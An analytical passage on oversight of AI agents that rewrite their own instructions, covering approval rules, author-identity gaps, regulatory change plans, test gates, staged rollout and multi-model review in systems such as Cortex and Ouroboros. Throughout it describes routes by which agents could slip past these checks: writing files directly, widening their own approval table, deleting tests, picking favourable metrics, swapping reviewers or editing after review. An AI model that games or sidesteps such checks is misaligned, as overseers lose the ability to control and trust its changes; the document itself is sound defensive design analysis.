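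ContextNest's check sits in the programming interface that changes a document's status, rather than in a button, but it protects only changes made through that interface. A vault is a folder of ordinary text files with the status written at the top of each document, so an agent that can run commands and write to that folder could change "draft" to "published" without calling the interface. ContextNest links the versions of a document with hashes, so later tampering breaks the chain. *ContextNest* acknowledges that this reveals tampering afterward but does not prevent it, and that someone with write access can alter the hashes too. Stewardship is also optional for other software that reads the format.

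EvoAgent might also let an agent bypass approval, because it can run code in a container that has the user's workspace attached. The tests that *EvoAgent* describes cover the proposal workflow but not this route, so an operator would need to check that code in the container cannot write to the skill files. In a harness such as OpenClaw, where the agent can edit its instruction files directly, an approval screen would achieve little unless the operator also removed the agent's write access to those files.

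### Whose name is on the change

A rule that compares the author with the approver depends on the names in the record. These can be misleading because agents often work under a person's account. If Ana asks an agent to change a shared instruction file, for example, the record may name her as the author even though the agent wrote the change.

| How the agent works | Recorded author | Recorded approver | Do the names differ? | Who has checked the change? |
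|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under its own account | Agent | Ana | Yes | Ana, who asked for it |
| Under Ana's account | Ana | Ana | No, so the rule blocks it | Ana, who asked for it |
| Under Ana's account | Ana | Ben | Yes | Ben |
| Under its own account, then approves under Ana's | Agent | Ana | Yes | Nobody |

When the agent commits the change under Ana's credentials, the rule sends it to Ben, which is good, but the history credits Ana with a line she may never have read. Ben may review it less closely because he assumes she thought about it. If the team later wants to remove everything the agent wrote, it will find the agent's edits mixed with Ana's.

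The last row is more dangerous because the check succeeds even though no person has looked at the change. This can happen whenever an agent with its own account can also get a person's password or access token. *ContextNest* cannot rule this out. It records which principal made each request but does not establish the principal's identity beyond the local system. The paper lists agent identity as the most urgent extension.

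In the first row, a real person, Ana, approved the change, but she may not be independent of it. Although she did not write the text, she chose the task and worded the request. If the request is based on a mistake, an edit that follows it faithfully will look correct to her.

GitHub treats someone in Ana's position as too close to the change. Its AI assistant, Copilot, includes a cloud agent that takes on a task and opens a pull request with the result. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, as of September 2026, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work can still approve the pull request, but that approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve. In 2025, when the agent was in preview, people who had started the work by assigning an issue to Copilot could not approve the pull request at all. Many projects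 keep AGENTS.md or similar files in the repository, so the current rule also covers changes that Copilot makes to its own instructions there.

EvoAgent takes the opposite approach, with the user whose conversations led to the proposal as the only approver. Both choices are reasonable in their setting, because a skill in EvoAgent belongs to one user and mostly affects her own work, whereas an instruction file in a shared repository affects the agent's behavior for everyone. The choice is harder for a personal assistant that can write to strangers or publish, because its owner is the only person available to approve a change, but other people bear much of the harm if she is wrong.

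GitHub's rule depends on the repository's settings, and the company has been giving administrators ways to reduce human involvement. By default, a person must approve automated workflows before they run on Copilot's changes, as with outside contributors' changes, because those workflows may have access to secrets. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this step. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number.

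That last setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. The announcement does not say whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it does, Ana could ask Copilot for a change in a repository that requires one approval, and Copilot could approve it even though GitHub would not accept Ana's own approval. An administrator who turns the setting on should at least leave the agents' instruction files out of the permitted paths.

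The German trade article *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams* (2026) reports that a new option lets administrators require one extra approval for pull requests that Copilot creates from a Microsoft Teams conversation, so a repository that normally needs two approvals would need three. GitHub can single out these pull requests only because they carry their own identity, which they would lack if the agent worked under Ana's name.

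### Approving a class of changes in advance

A person who cannot read 48 edits a day might instead approve certain kinds of edits once and let the agent make them without further approval. Two sets of product regulations already allow something similar.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn once they are on the market, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

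The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In its guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

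Neither provision mentions instruction files, but both could plausibly cover them. Recital 128 of the AI Act describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that rewrites its own instructions does this even though its weights stay the same, but "learn" could arguably refer only to training a model on data. The argument is simpler for medical devices, because an instruction file that shapes a device's output is part of its software, so changing the file changes the device.

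In practice, these rules cover much less. Article 43(4) concerns only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and most personal assistants are not high-risk. The provider also has to know the changes in advance. The maker of a hiring agent could state that it will learn each client's job titles and preferred interview times, but could hardly specify in advance whatever the agent might later find useful. The FDA likewise expects specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the device has to stay within its intended use. A plan could not give an agent general permission to improve its instructions, but it might let the agent add a hospital's abbreviations to a glossary, provided that the device passes a fixed set of tests after each addition.

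Under the Act's definition of a substantial modification, an edit outside the plan requires a new assessment in the EU only if it also changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. A line telling the hiring agent to keep its messages short would probably do neither, but a line about how to rank applicants might do both.

The two schemes differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company can therefore both decide which changes its agent may make and approve that decision.

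### Who decides which class a change belongs to

Once someone has approved a class of changes, a person or a program has to decide whether each new edit belongs to it. The easiest method is to sort edits by file, as GitHub does when an administrator lists the paths that Copilot may approve. Software can do this without judgement, but the method doesn't distinguish a corrected typo from a new instruction in the same file.

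Cortex, an agent system that edits files and runs training jobs on its user's machines, instead classifies changes by "behavioral impact, not file category" (*Safety and Approvals*). The agent may fix a typo in a skill without approval, but it needs approval to add a workflow step to the same skill. It also needs approval to create a skill or to change CORTEX.md, the file that contains the safety rules. Some actions, such as installing system-level packages, are forbidden even with approval.

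This is the better criterion, since the harm comes from what the agent does and not from which file it edits, though it is much harder to apply. Cortex lets the agent reword a skill's description without asking, on the assumption that this does not affect behaviour. But a harness often uses the description to decide when to load the skill. In *EvoAgent*, if no keyword matches a request, the harness computes a similarity score between the request and each skill's description, and loads the closest skill if the score is at least 0.75. If a new wording raised the score for some type of request from 0.73 to 0.76, the skill could start to run on requests it had never handled. Neither the agent nor a person reading the edit could tell this without computing the new scores.

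In Cortex, the agent classifies each change itself. Before any nontrivial operation, it runs the need-approval skill, which contains a copy of the table of classes. If the agent concludes that it needs approval, it writes the proposed change, the reason and the likely impact to a file called PENDING_APPROVALS.md and stops until the user responds through Slack, a messaging service. Otherwise it goes ahead. The agent therefore decides whether the operation is trivial and whether it affects behaviour before a person hears about the change. Cortex instructs the agent "when in doubt, queue it", but an agent that has misjudged the effect of its own edit may not be in doubt.

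The agent could also alter the copy of the table that it consults. Changing the original in CORTEX.md always needs approval, but the copy is part of a skill, and the agent may edit skills without asking if it considers the changes non-behavioural. If it slightly widened the class of permitted edits while tidying the table's wording, it would apply the wider class from then on. Cortex has a mechanism outside the model that holds a plan until the user clicks a button in Slack, but it starts only when the agent submits a plan.

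Other systems rely less on the agent's own label. *Action Tiers & Safety Gates*, by rfxn, describes one such system, Blacklight. Its agent assigns each action to a tier, but a separate program called the Runner enforces the gate and also checks the type of command. This works for commands because software can recognise a deletion however the agent labels it, but a sentence added to an instruction file has no comparable type.

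GitHub uses models for similar decisions about actions. In Copilot's assisted permissions mode, a language model evaluates each request to run a command or open a file, and the user sees only the requests that the model does not classify as clearly safe (GitHub, 2026). The German trade article *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026) describes a feature in which the agent rates its own confidence in each change to an issue, such as adding a label or closing a report. The system applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others for a person. Confidence would be a poor basis for classifying self-edits, because the agent in the invoice example could have been entirely confident that its owner wanted fewer questions.

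A more cautious harness could itself classify each edit, treating any edit to text that the model reads as a change in behaviour. The classification would then not depend on the agent's judgement, but the owner would again have to read nearly all of the 48 edits a day.

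## Testing and staging changes before they persist

The third way of handling self-edits is to test them. A program outside the agent runs it with the proposed change on recorded or live tasks, and the scores determine whether the change persists. These trials can reveal effects that nobody can see by reading the edit. For example, an edited skill description may raise its similarity score for some request past the threshold for loading the skill.

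An instruction matters only through what the model does after reading it, so it makes sense to test that directly. Tests use machine time instead of the owner's attention, and could keep up with 48 edits a day. They also do not depend on the agent's explanation of its edit, which helps even when the explanation is true. An agent may correctly report that a new rule prevents yesterday's mistake, and a careful reviewer may confirm it, while the rule makes the agent do worse on other tasks that neither of them thought to check.

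The main weakness of testing is that it covers only the cases someone has included. To reject the rule about paying known suppliers without asking, the harness would need a recorded task in which the agent was right to stop and ask.

### From proof to measurement

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so their system tests changes experimentally instead. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), had already used measured results to decide which changes to keep in the program around a language model.

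In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code and then attempts programming tasks. To save money, the system first tests each new version on 10 tasks. If the version can still edit code, the system tests it on 50 more, and it extends the test to 200 tasks in total only if the version looks like one of the best so far. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%.

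The system keeps almost every version that still works, including versions that score worse than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The best agent's ancestry includes two such drops in score. This is a reasonable way to search inside a sandbox, where nobody depends on any particular version. The owner of a deployed assistant depends on the current version every day, so she also needs to know what a change has broken. According to *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine can both keep a change without requiring that tasks that used to go well still do.

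### Detect, Notice, Heal, Validate

The self-healing harness adds that condition. It is a layer of software around an otherwise unmodified agent, and it works in four steps.

In the Detect step, an evaluation service scores each turn of the agent's work from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the agent has not finished, so the harness tracks how the scores change. If ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best one, the harness checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments. If either score is below 0.5, the harness saves the session as a failure case that it can run again.

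In the Notice step, the harness posts its finding in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent's context contains only an index of its rule files and waiting notices, and the agent chooses when to open them.

In the Heal step, the agent reads the notice, inspects the turn that went wrong and writes a rule. In the paper's example, an agent that keeps applying destructive actions to the wrong file proposes "verify the target path before any destructive action."

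In the Validate step, the harness replays recorded sessions with the new rule in force and compares the scores with the original ones. It uses up to three failure cases that resemble the problem and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where at least some of the scores were good. If Δ is the new score minus the old one, the harness admits the rule when both of these conditions hold:

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target metric in at least one failure case
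- Δ > −0.05 on every metric in every replayed case

Suppose the bill-paying agent stalled on a stationery order because it asked its owner about every line. It proposes the rule "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking." On replay, task completion in the failure case rises by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52. But in one protected case, where the agent had rightly stopped to ask about a supplier's new bank details, the score for correct tool use falls by 0.08, from 0.90 to 0.82. That drop breaks the second condition, so the harness rejects the rule even though the gain is larger than the loss.

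The agent then proposes "Do not ask about an invoice that matches an approved order." The failure case again gains 0.12, but the protected case falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. This 0.03 loss is within the margin, so the harness accepts the rule.

Replay compares each score with the one recorded when the harness first saved the session, so it can catch small losses that add up on the same case. If a later rule lowered the protected case's score by another 0.03, replay would measure a total drop of 0.06 and the rule would fail. The harness catches this only if it happens to pick that case again, because it replays at most two protected cases per round and does not look for the ones most relevant to the rule.

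### What the paired runs found

The experiment compared the same agent with and without the harness on three benchmarks. AppWorld has long tasks in simulated apps, Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, and τ²-bench has one set of airline conversations and one of retail conversations. The agent was tested with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of these four models ran all four task sets, which makes 16 pairs of runs, with four trials of each task.

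The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness promoted 1,244 and retired 1,062. Replay decided 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule had helped with the failure that prompted it but made a protected case worse. A harness that tested each rule only on the failure that prompted it would have kept all 211.

The 55% is a share of rejections, not of all edits. Replay also led to 420 promotions, so the 211 rules make up 26% of the 803 proposals decided by replay.

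Some of those 211 may have failed by chance. Each rule was scored on four metrics in five sessions, so it had twenty opportunities to fall below the margin. If a rule had no effect, but each score had a 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 anyway, the harness would reject it 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming the scores vary independently. The researchers did not measure how often a second replay would produce the same result. Some drops were large, including one of 0.60 in task completion, and are unlikely to be noise. With only two protected cases per round, the harness must also have missed some real damage. The result shows that conflicts between a fix and earlier successes are common enough to matter, but it does not give a reliable rate.

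It is also unclear how many of the promoted rules were ever tested on a protected case. When the harness cannot replay, it uses a forward trial, which leaves the rule in force for the next three sessions and counts how often the failure recurs. According to the paper, this weaker test decided every verdict that replay did not. That would be about 1,430 rules on AppWorld and τ²-bench, but the paper's log for those benchmarks contains only 439 forward-trial events. The researchers warn that events and rules do not match one to one, but this does not obviously explain such a large gap.

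Task-completion scores rose in all 16 pairs, but only two of the 95% confidence intervals for the increase exclude zero. In these two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra (interval +0.006 to +0.040) and by 0.032 on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.003 to +0.061). Increases in all 16 pairs would be very unlikely if the harness had no effect, even accounting for the tasks the pairs share.

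The gate may not be what raised the scores, however. An agent in the harness also receives notices while it works, so it can correct its course mid-task. The largest gain, 0.146, came on Terminal-Bench, where the harness cannot replay and rejected none of the 70 proposed rules. That is some evidence against crediting the gate, although the figure is very imprecise because the set has only ten tasks.

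Running the tasks cost $177.06 without the harness and $211.46 with it. The agents' repair work added $92.90, bringing the total to 1.72 times the baseline. The paper reports that wall-clock time increased roughly 1.7 to 7 times, mostly because each turn waits for the evaluation to finish. In one run, the average trial went from 20 seconds to 175, nearly nine times as long. That delay might be acceptable for a report the agent prepares overnight, but hardly for a conversation.

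### The same proposals behind different gates

Isolating the gate's effect would require a run in which the same agent's rules take effect without passing through the gate. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes such a run, which would admit rules immediately and leave the later checks unchanged, but the researchers did not carry it out. Adding the 211 rejected rules back would not replace that run, because once a bad rule is in force, the agent meets different failures and proposes different rules.

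Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a related comparison. They took SkillOpt, a system that improves an agent's skill document, and put two different gates behind it, with the same number of proposals and the same token budget. SkillOpt's own gate accepts an edit whenever the total score on a validation set rises. The SAGE gate compares the old and new versions item by item. If the edit fixes *w* items and breaks *ℓ*, it has to meet three conditions:

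*w* − *λℓ* > 0,  *p* < *α*,  *ℓ*/*n* ≤ *τ*

Here *λ* is at least 1 and sets how much more a broken item counts than a fixed one, *n* is the number of items the old version solved, and *τ* is the largest share of those items that an edit may break. The probability of getting a record this good by luck alone is *p*, and *α* is the largest *p* the gate allows.

With *λ* = 1, chance alone is equally likely to fix or break each item that changed. SkillOpt's gate accepts an edit that fixes five items and breaks three, because the total rises. But chance alone would produce five or more fixes out of eight changes 36% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the edit helps. Eight fixes and no breakages would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

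In 19 of 20 settings, across five benchmarks and four models, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved items with SAGE. The final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. With the DeepSeek-V4 model on the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, breakage fell from 36.5% to zero and the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. The higher scores are better evidence than the drop in breakage, which is partly built in because SAGE rejects edits for breaking solved items. However, they only show that a strict gate works better than a lenient one, because no setting was tested without a gate.

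*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats each round of changes to an agent as a candidate software release, with a gate that checks which tasks flip from pass to fail. In one round on a tool-use benchmark, the gate rejected a candidate that fixed 42 tasks but broke 28, despite the net gain. Zhang also ran the procedure with and without the gate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Without the gate, the agent's final test score was slightly higher (35.0 against 34.2), but its updates broke 95 working cases along the way (14.8%) instead of 18 (3.1%), and four of those updates exceeded the preset limit for a bad release.

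A gate thus protects working behaviour more reliably than it raises average scores. Wang and colleagues found the largest gains on the benchmarks where the lenient gate had let through the most damage, so a gate's effect on the average score probably depends on how harmful the ungated edits are. An owner who relies on an agent to pay her bills would be right to give up 0.8 points to avoid five times as many breakages.

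Even a gate that judges single edits well can make many mistakes over hundreds of them. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, about fifty in a thousand will be accepted. SAGE limits the error in each comparison but not over a whole sequence, and it reuses the same validation items throughout. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive proposal a smaller share of one overall error budget and keeps the old version when the evidence is inconclusive.

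Lonkar uses the same method, allotting 6*α*/(π²*j*²) from a total budget *α* to the *j*-th proposal. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the allotments never total more than *α*, however many edits the agent proposes. With a budget of 5%, the first proposal gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%.

Such small slices require a lot of evidence. In Lonkar's simulation, with an unbiased evaluator, the gate accepted only 53% of the good edits when it had 5,000 audit samples and 5,000 calibration samples for each edit and metric. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. The self-healing harness bases its verdicts on five sessions, so they are much less certain, but few owners would rerun 20,000 tasks to test a minor edit such as an instruction to keep replies short.

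### Seventy rules that had each passed

One run in the self-healing experiment, AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, got worse as it went on. The researchers split the run into quarters and compared each task with the same task in the run without the harness.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in task-completion score | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 |

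Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text the model read each turn grew from 1.50 to 2.52 times the baseline. Every rule had passed its own test. The advantage fell by 0.033 while the agent gained 57 rules, or about 0.0006 per rule if they all contributed equally. A test designed to detect drops of 0.05 cannot detect an effect about one-eightieth that size.

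The harness has a second check intended for this kind of problem. It replays every stored case under all active rules and fails the rule set if any case has dropped by 0.05 or more on any metric. The check could not have detected this decline, partly because it replays only sessions that had once gone wrong, while the loss was spread across all tasks. The loss on a typical task was also well below 0.05. Replaying a stored case also may not recreate what happens when the agent searches a large, live collection of rules and finds the wrong ones.

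The researchers suggest that the rules may compete for the model's attention or contradict each other, but their data cannot separate the two causes. Other work makes both plausible. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested a memory store whose facts never changed and found that accuracy still fell as the store grew, because the right fact often no longer reached the model. The answers remained well formed, so a user would not have noticed the decline.

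*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep only the directly credited person when a source lists several directors. This rule was correct where the agent learned it but lowered the score on a later task. The system then narrowed the rule's scope without changing its wording, so the rule still helped with the questions it suited. A gate that could only admit or reject the rule would have either lost that benefit or allowed the harm.

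The way the self-healing harness selects rules to show may make competition for attention worse. When the agent opens a rule file with a search query, the harness shows only the eight best-matching active rules, but it always shows rules that are still on trial. A rule is therefore guaranteed to appear while it is being tested, but may not appear after it passes.

Adding rules does not always hurt performance. With GPT-5.6 Terra on the same tasks, the number of rules rose from 10 to 47 and the advantage stayed positive in every quarter. Of the five runs with data for each quarter, three improved over time and two declined. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that agents did almost equally well with only the skills for the current task as with a growing pool of all skills so far. By contrast, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports worse results when a model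 merged lessons from many tasks into one memory.

The declining run shows that a pool of skills can degrade even when the system accepts only improvements. *SkillClaw* (2026) presents a system that tests each revised skill against the old one overnight, and claims that the pool cannot degrade because the system accepts only improvements. That would follow if every test covered every task and the skills never affected one another.

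An operator could check for gradual decline by occasionally running a sample of ordinary tasks with all the self-written rules switched off, much as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* does with skill documents. If the agent does as well without the rules, the operator should remove some. The self-healing harness doesn't limit the number of rules, so nothing else in it forces the operator to remove any.

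### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its tests, its next rule only has to pass the tests it has kept. The agent can delete a useful test without bad intent. For example, the bill-paying agent might be tidying its files and find the recorded session in which it asked about new bank details. Under its current rules it should ask less, so the session looks out of date and the agent deletes it. With that test gone, the next rule that removes a useful question will pass.

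The self-healing harness therefore keeps the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases and the record of promotions outside the agent's tools. Similarly, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite their own code but cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks which agents to modify next. Zhang and colleagues defer making that procedure editable to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems in which the procedure for self-modification is itself editable.

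An agent can also influence the verdict without editing a test. When the self-healing harness has no direct measure of whether a task succeeded, it judges a rule by the metric that the rule declares. The agent writes the rule, so it can choose which metric has to improve, but it cannot avoid the condition that no other metric may fall.

An agent that sees which test tasks it failed can also write rules that fit only those tasks. Lonkar therefore treats a test sample as used up once its results reach whatever writes the edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), whose agents edit their own weights instead of text, reserves some practice tasks that the agent cannot request while experimenting. Once an edit looks good to the agent, it may request one confirmation test on the reserved tasks. One night, an edit looked consistently good during practice but brought no improvement on 256 tasks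 that the agent had not tuned on, and the agent withdrew it.

The self-healing design also assumes that the agent is not trying to get around it. It does not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores a rule through another channel, or writes a rule whose harm no metric detects. An agent could use another channel without trying to evade the gate, because an idea rejected as a rule may survive in its memory notes. EvoAgent and NanoClaw leave the same gap.

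Scores can also be wrong when the tests are protected. While developing the AppWorld runs, the researchers found that the model judging the agent's work was penalising it for using the harness's own tools. These penalties appeared in 14% of the explanations they sampled and produced 31 unjustified scores of zero. After they changed the judge's instructions, the share fell to 0.17%. An agent that learned from the earlier scores could have written itself an instruction to avoid those tools, even for looking up its own rules.

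Lonkar's simulation shows how much a biased evaluator can matter. It ran 3,000 campaigns with ten candidate edits each, and about half of the edits were harmful. When the evaluator overrated every edit by 0.25, a gate that relied on its ratings accepted at least one harmful edit in 2,997 campaigns. A gate that first compared the evaluator with a more trusted procedure on separate samples accepted none. Taking more samples did not help the first gate, because larger samples reduce random error but not the evaluator's bias.

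### Replay, forward trial and limited rollout

Staging means trying a change with limited effect before making it permanent. Replay and the forward trial are two forms of staging. Software teams also use limited rollout, often called a canary release, and shadow mode, in which the new version only records what it would have done.

| Form of staging | How it works | What it compares | Who bears the harm if the change is bad |
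|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The harness reruns recorded tasks with the change in force | Scores on the same tasks before and after | Nobody, if the tasks run on copies of real systems |
| Shadow mode | The old version acts while the new one logs its choices | The two versions' choices on live tasks | Nobody |
| Forward trial | The change applies to the next few sessions | How often the failure occurs before and after | The owner and anyone the agent deals with |
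| Limited rollout | The change applies to a small share of users, tasks or tools | Results against limits set in advance | That share |

Replay gives the best evidence of the four, but it needs an environment that the harness can reset. The harness cannot replay tasks on Terminal-Bench, because validating a single rule would mean rebuilding the whole task environment. It could replay the airline tasks, but many replays stopped before reaching the behaviour they were supposed to test, because the researchers had set the length limit in agent turns while the benchmark counted individual messages. For the bill-paying agent, someone would have to build a dummy bank so that a replay doesn't pay the courier again. SkillClaw's nightly tests need the same precaution, since they run the day's tasks with the full set of tools on users' idle machines.

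The forward trial needs no reset, but it is a weak test. A rule passes if the failure disappears or if its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points from the earlier rate. When there is no history, the harness sets the earlier rate to 100%, so a rule passes if even one of the three sessions avoids the failure. If the failure occurs by chance in half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing will pass 87.5% of the time, because the failure will occur in all three sessions only one time in eight. The trial also has no protected cases, so it cannot show what else the rule has broken.

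The harness lets a candidate rule influence the agent during the trial, even though the rule is not yet permanent. This hardly matters for a rule about formatting. But if the bill-paying agent were trying out "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking", it could pay the courier in the first session, and rejecting the rule after the third session would not bring the money back.

A limited rollout reduces this exposure. In Lonkar's scheme, a change passes through four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. During the canary stage, the operator can limit the new version to a share of requests, to certain users, tools or data, or to a set number of tool calls. The operator also decides beforehand what will stop the trial and who may stop it. Changes to wording might need only a brief trial, while changes to payments or permissions would need a longer one and perhaps a person's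 approval.

The agent must not change itself during the canary stage, because the version being tried out would no longer be the one that passed the tests. An assistant that takes notes all day could meet this condition only if the harness froze its memory, and it would then forget what its owner told it during the trial.

Lonkar suggests shadow mode or human approval instead of a live trial for agents that can alter records or trigger outside processes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers a different kind of learning system, also recommends shadow mode before any live exposure when the system controls a safety-critical network. In shadow mode, the bill-paying agent's current version would ask about the courier's invoice as usual, while the version with the new rule would only record that it would have paid. The owner could read a week of such differences in a few minutes.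 Shadow mode is less informative for long tasks, because once the two versions choose differently, they would face different situations, and only the current version's situation actually occurs.

A personal assistant also has no small group of users on whom to try a change first. *MOSS* (2026) explains that a canary release is a poor fit for an agent that rewrites its own source code, because only one copy of the agent is running and it is tied to one user's sessions, memory and credentials. To run two versions side by side, the operator would have to send each session consistently to the same version or move the user's data between them. The system instead tests the new version beforehand and replaces the old one only when the user gives the command.

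The owner of the bill-paying agent could limit a trial by task, for instance by applying a new rule only to invoices under €50 for a week. But the old and new versions would still share one memory, so a note the agent made under the trial rule could keep affecting larger payments after she withdrew the rule.

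## Having other models review the change

One or more other models read each proposed change, and the harness keeps it only if they approve. A reviewing model doesn't need a recorded task to judge an edit. For example, it can flag that the rule about known suppliers would let the agent pay a firm it has used only once.

Models can review edits as fast as agents write them and, unlike people, they don't tire. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

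Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. The experiment also used commands, which can be easier to judge than self-edits. Anyone can see that a command to delete a database is dangerous, but recognizing the danger in a self-edit such as "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking" requires knowing what the owner meant.

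An owner can also require several models to approve each edit. If three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful edits and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.8% (0.2³). If they all miss the same edits, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more good edits. Three reviewers that each wrongly object to 10% of good edits will block 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), again assuming independent mistakes.

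Models from different companies may be less likely to make the same mistakes. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* describes four models reviewing a code change that connected image editing to two outside providers. Only Claude flagged that one provider accepts a single image at a time, and only GPT-5 Codex flagged that the code dropped a content-moderation setting. This is one example, and four runs of the same model might also have caught both bugs.

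### How Ouroboros commits a change to itself

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, present an open-source harness whose agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. All of these sit in a version-controlled repository, and later tasks run on whatever version the agent last committed. Sometimes the agent's task is simply to improve itself, and finishing one improvement can schedule the next. At other times, a fault in its ordinary work prompts the change. Both kinds go through the same steps:

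1. Fixed checks, written as ordinary code, examine the version number, the boundaries around data, and size limits.
2. The harness computes a fingerprint of the diff, the exact set of lines that the change would add and remove.
3. A panel of models reviews the diff. If the panel falls short of its quorum, the harness cannot record a clean pass.
4. The harness computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed.
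5. The harness commits the change.

Two fingerprints are needed because the agent could change the files while the panel is reading. Suppose it submits the rule "Do not ask about an invoice that matches an approved order" and then, to save space, cuts everything after "invoice". Without the second fingerprint, the harness would commit the shortened rule, which the panel never approved. Any new write also voids the review evidence collected so far.

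The quorum prevents the harness from treating missing reviews as approval, for example when a model provider is down, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are different models. According to a May 2026 README for the desktop version of *Ouroboros*, the panel had three places. For owners with access only to OpenAI's or only to Anthropic's models, the harness could fill one place with the agent's main model and the other two with its lighter model. If the owner had chosen the same model for both roles, that model would fill all three places, and the author and every reviewer would have the same weights.

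An agent could also weaken the panel without changing the review code, by replacing a reviewer with a less careful model. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat any change of model as an audited configuration change, because a different model may refuse less, cost far more or be easier to hijack.

The panel judges each diff against a numbered list of principles called the constitution. The list supplies review criteria, which ungated agents often lack. The harness blocks ordinary writes to the constitution and rereads its full text from disk on every task loop, so a long context cannot push part of it out, which can happen to an OpenClaw instruction file. The agent cannot delete or demote the five core principles. One requires several models to review every self-modification. Another lets the agent rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile, but not delete the profile.

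Some principles give reviewers something definite to check, such as the requirement that every commit raise the version number. Others depend almost entirely on judgement. For example, two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether an edit meets the principle that a change should improve capability, memory and continuity together.

The exact wording of the principles can change a reviewer's decision. The May README says the first principle, Agency, "wins all conflicts". The abridged text in the paper adds that the agent may not use its agency to bypass reviewed change control, and that the operator can always shut it down, roll it back or replace it. A reviewer that had only the README's summary might have used it to justify approving a change that loosened the review.

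The owner controls two settings, one of which limits what the agent may edit. In light mode, the agent can't edit anything in its own repository. In advanced mode, it can edit ordinary files but not the ones that govern it. In pro mode, it can also edit the governing files, subject to review.

The other setting, context mode, determines how much the reviewers see. In both low and max mode, the panel reads the diff and can block the change. Max mode adds a reviewer that reads the whole repository and judges how the change fits the agent's goals, prompts and existing code.

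Reviewers who see the whole repository can catch damage that doesn't show in a diff. Suppose the bill-paying agent adds the line "If two rules conflict, follow the newer one." A panel that sees only the diff might unanimously approve this harmless-looking line. But if an old rule in another file requires the agent to ask about new bank details, and a newer one requires it to ask fewer questions, the added line cancels the safeguard. The harness records which models reviewed each change and how much of the repository they saw, so an owner can later find the changes that passed without the wider review.

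### Hope's 161 days

Hope is the longest-running Ouroboros agent with public documentation. By 6 August 2026, it had run for 161 days, dealt with about 3,600 people, and spent about $110,600 on model use. People can point out faults and suggest changes, but the agent decides which to pursue. For example, when users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and committed a reviewed fix.

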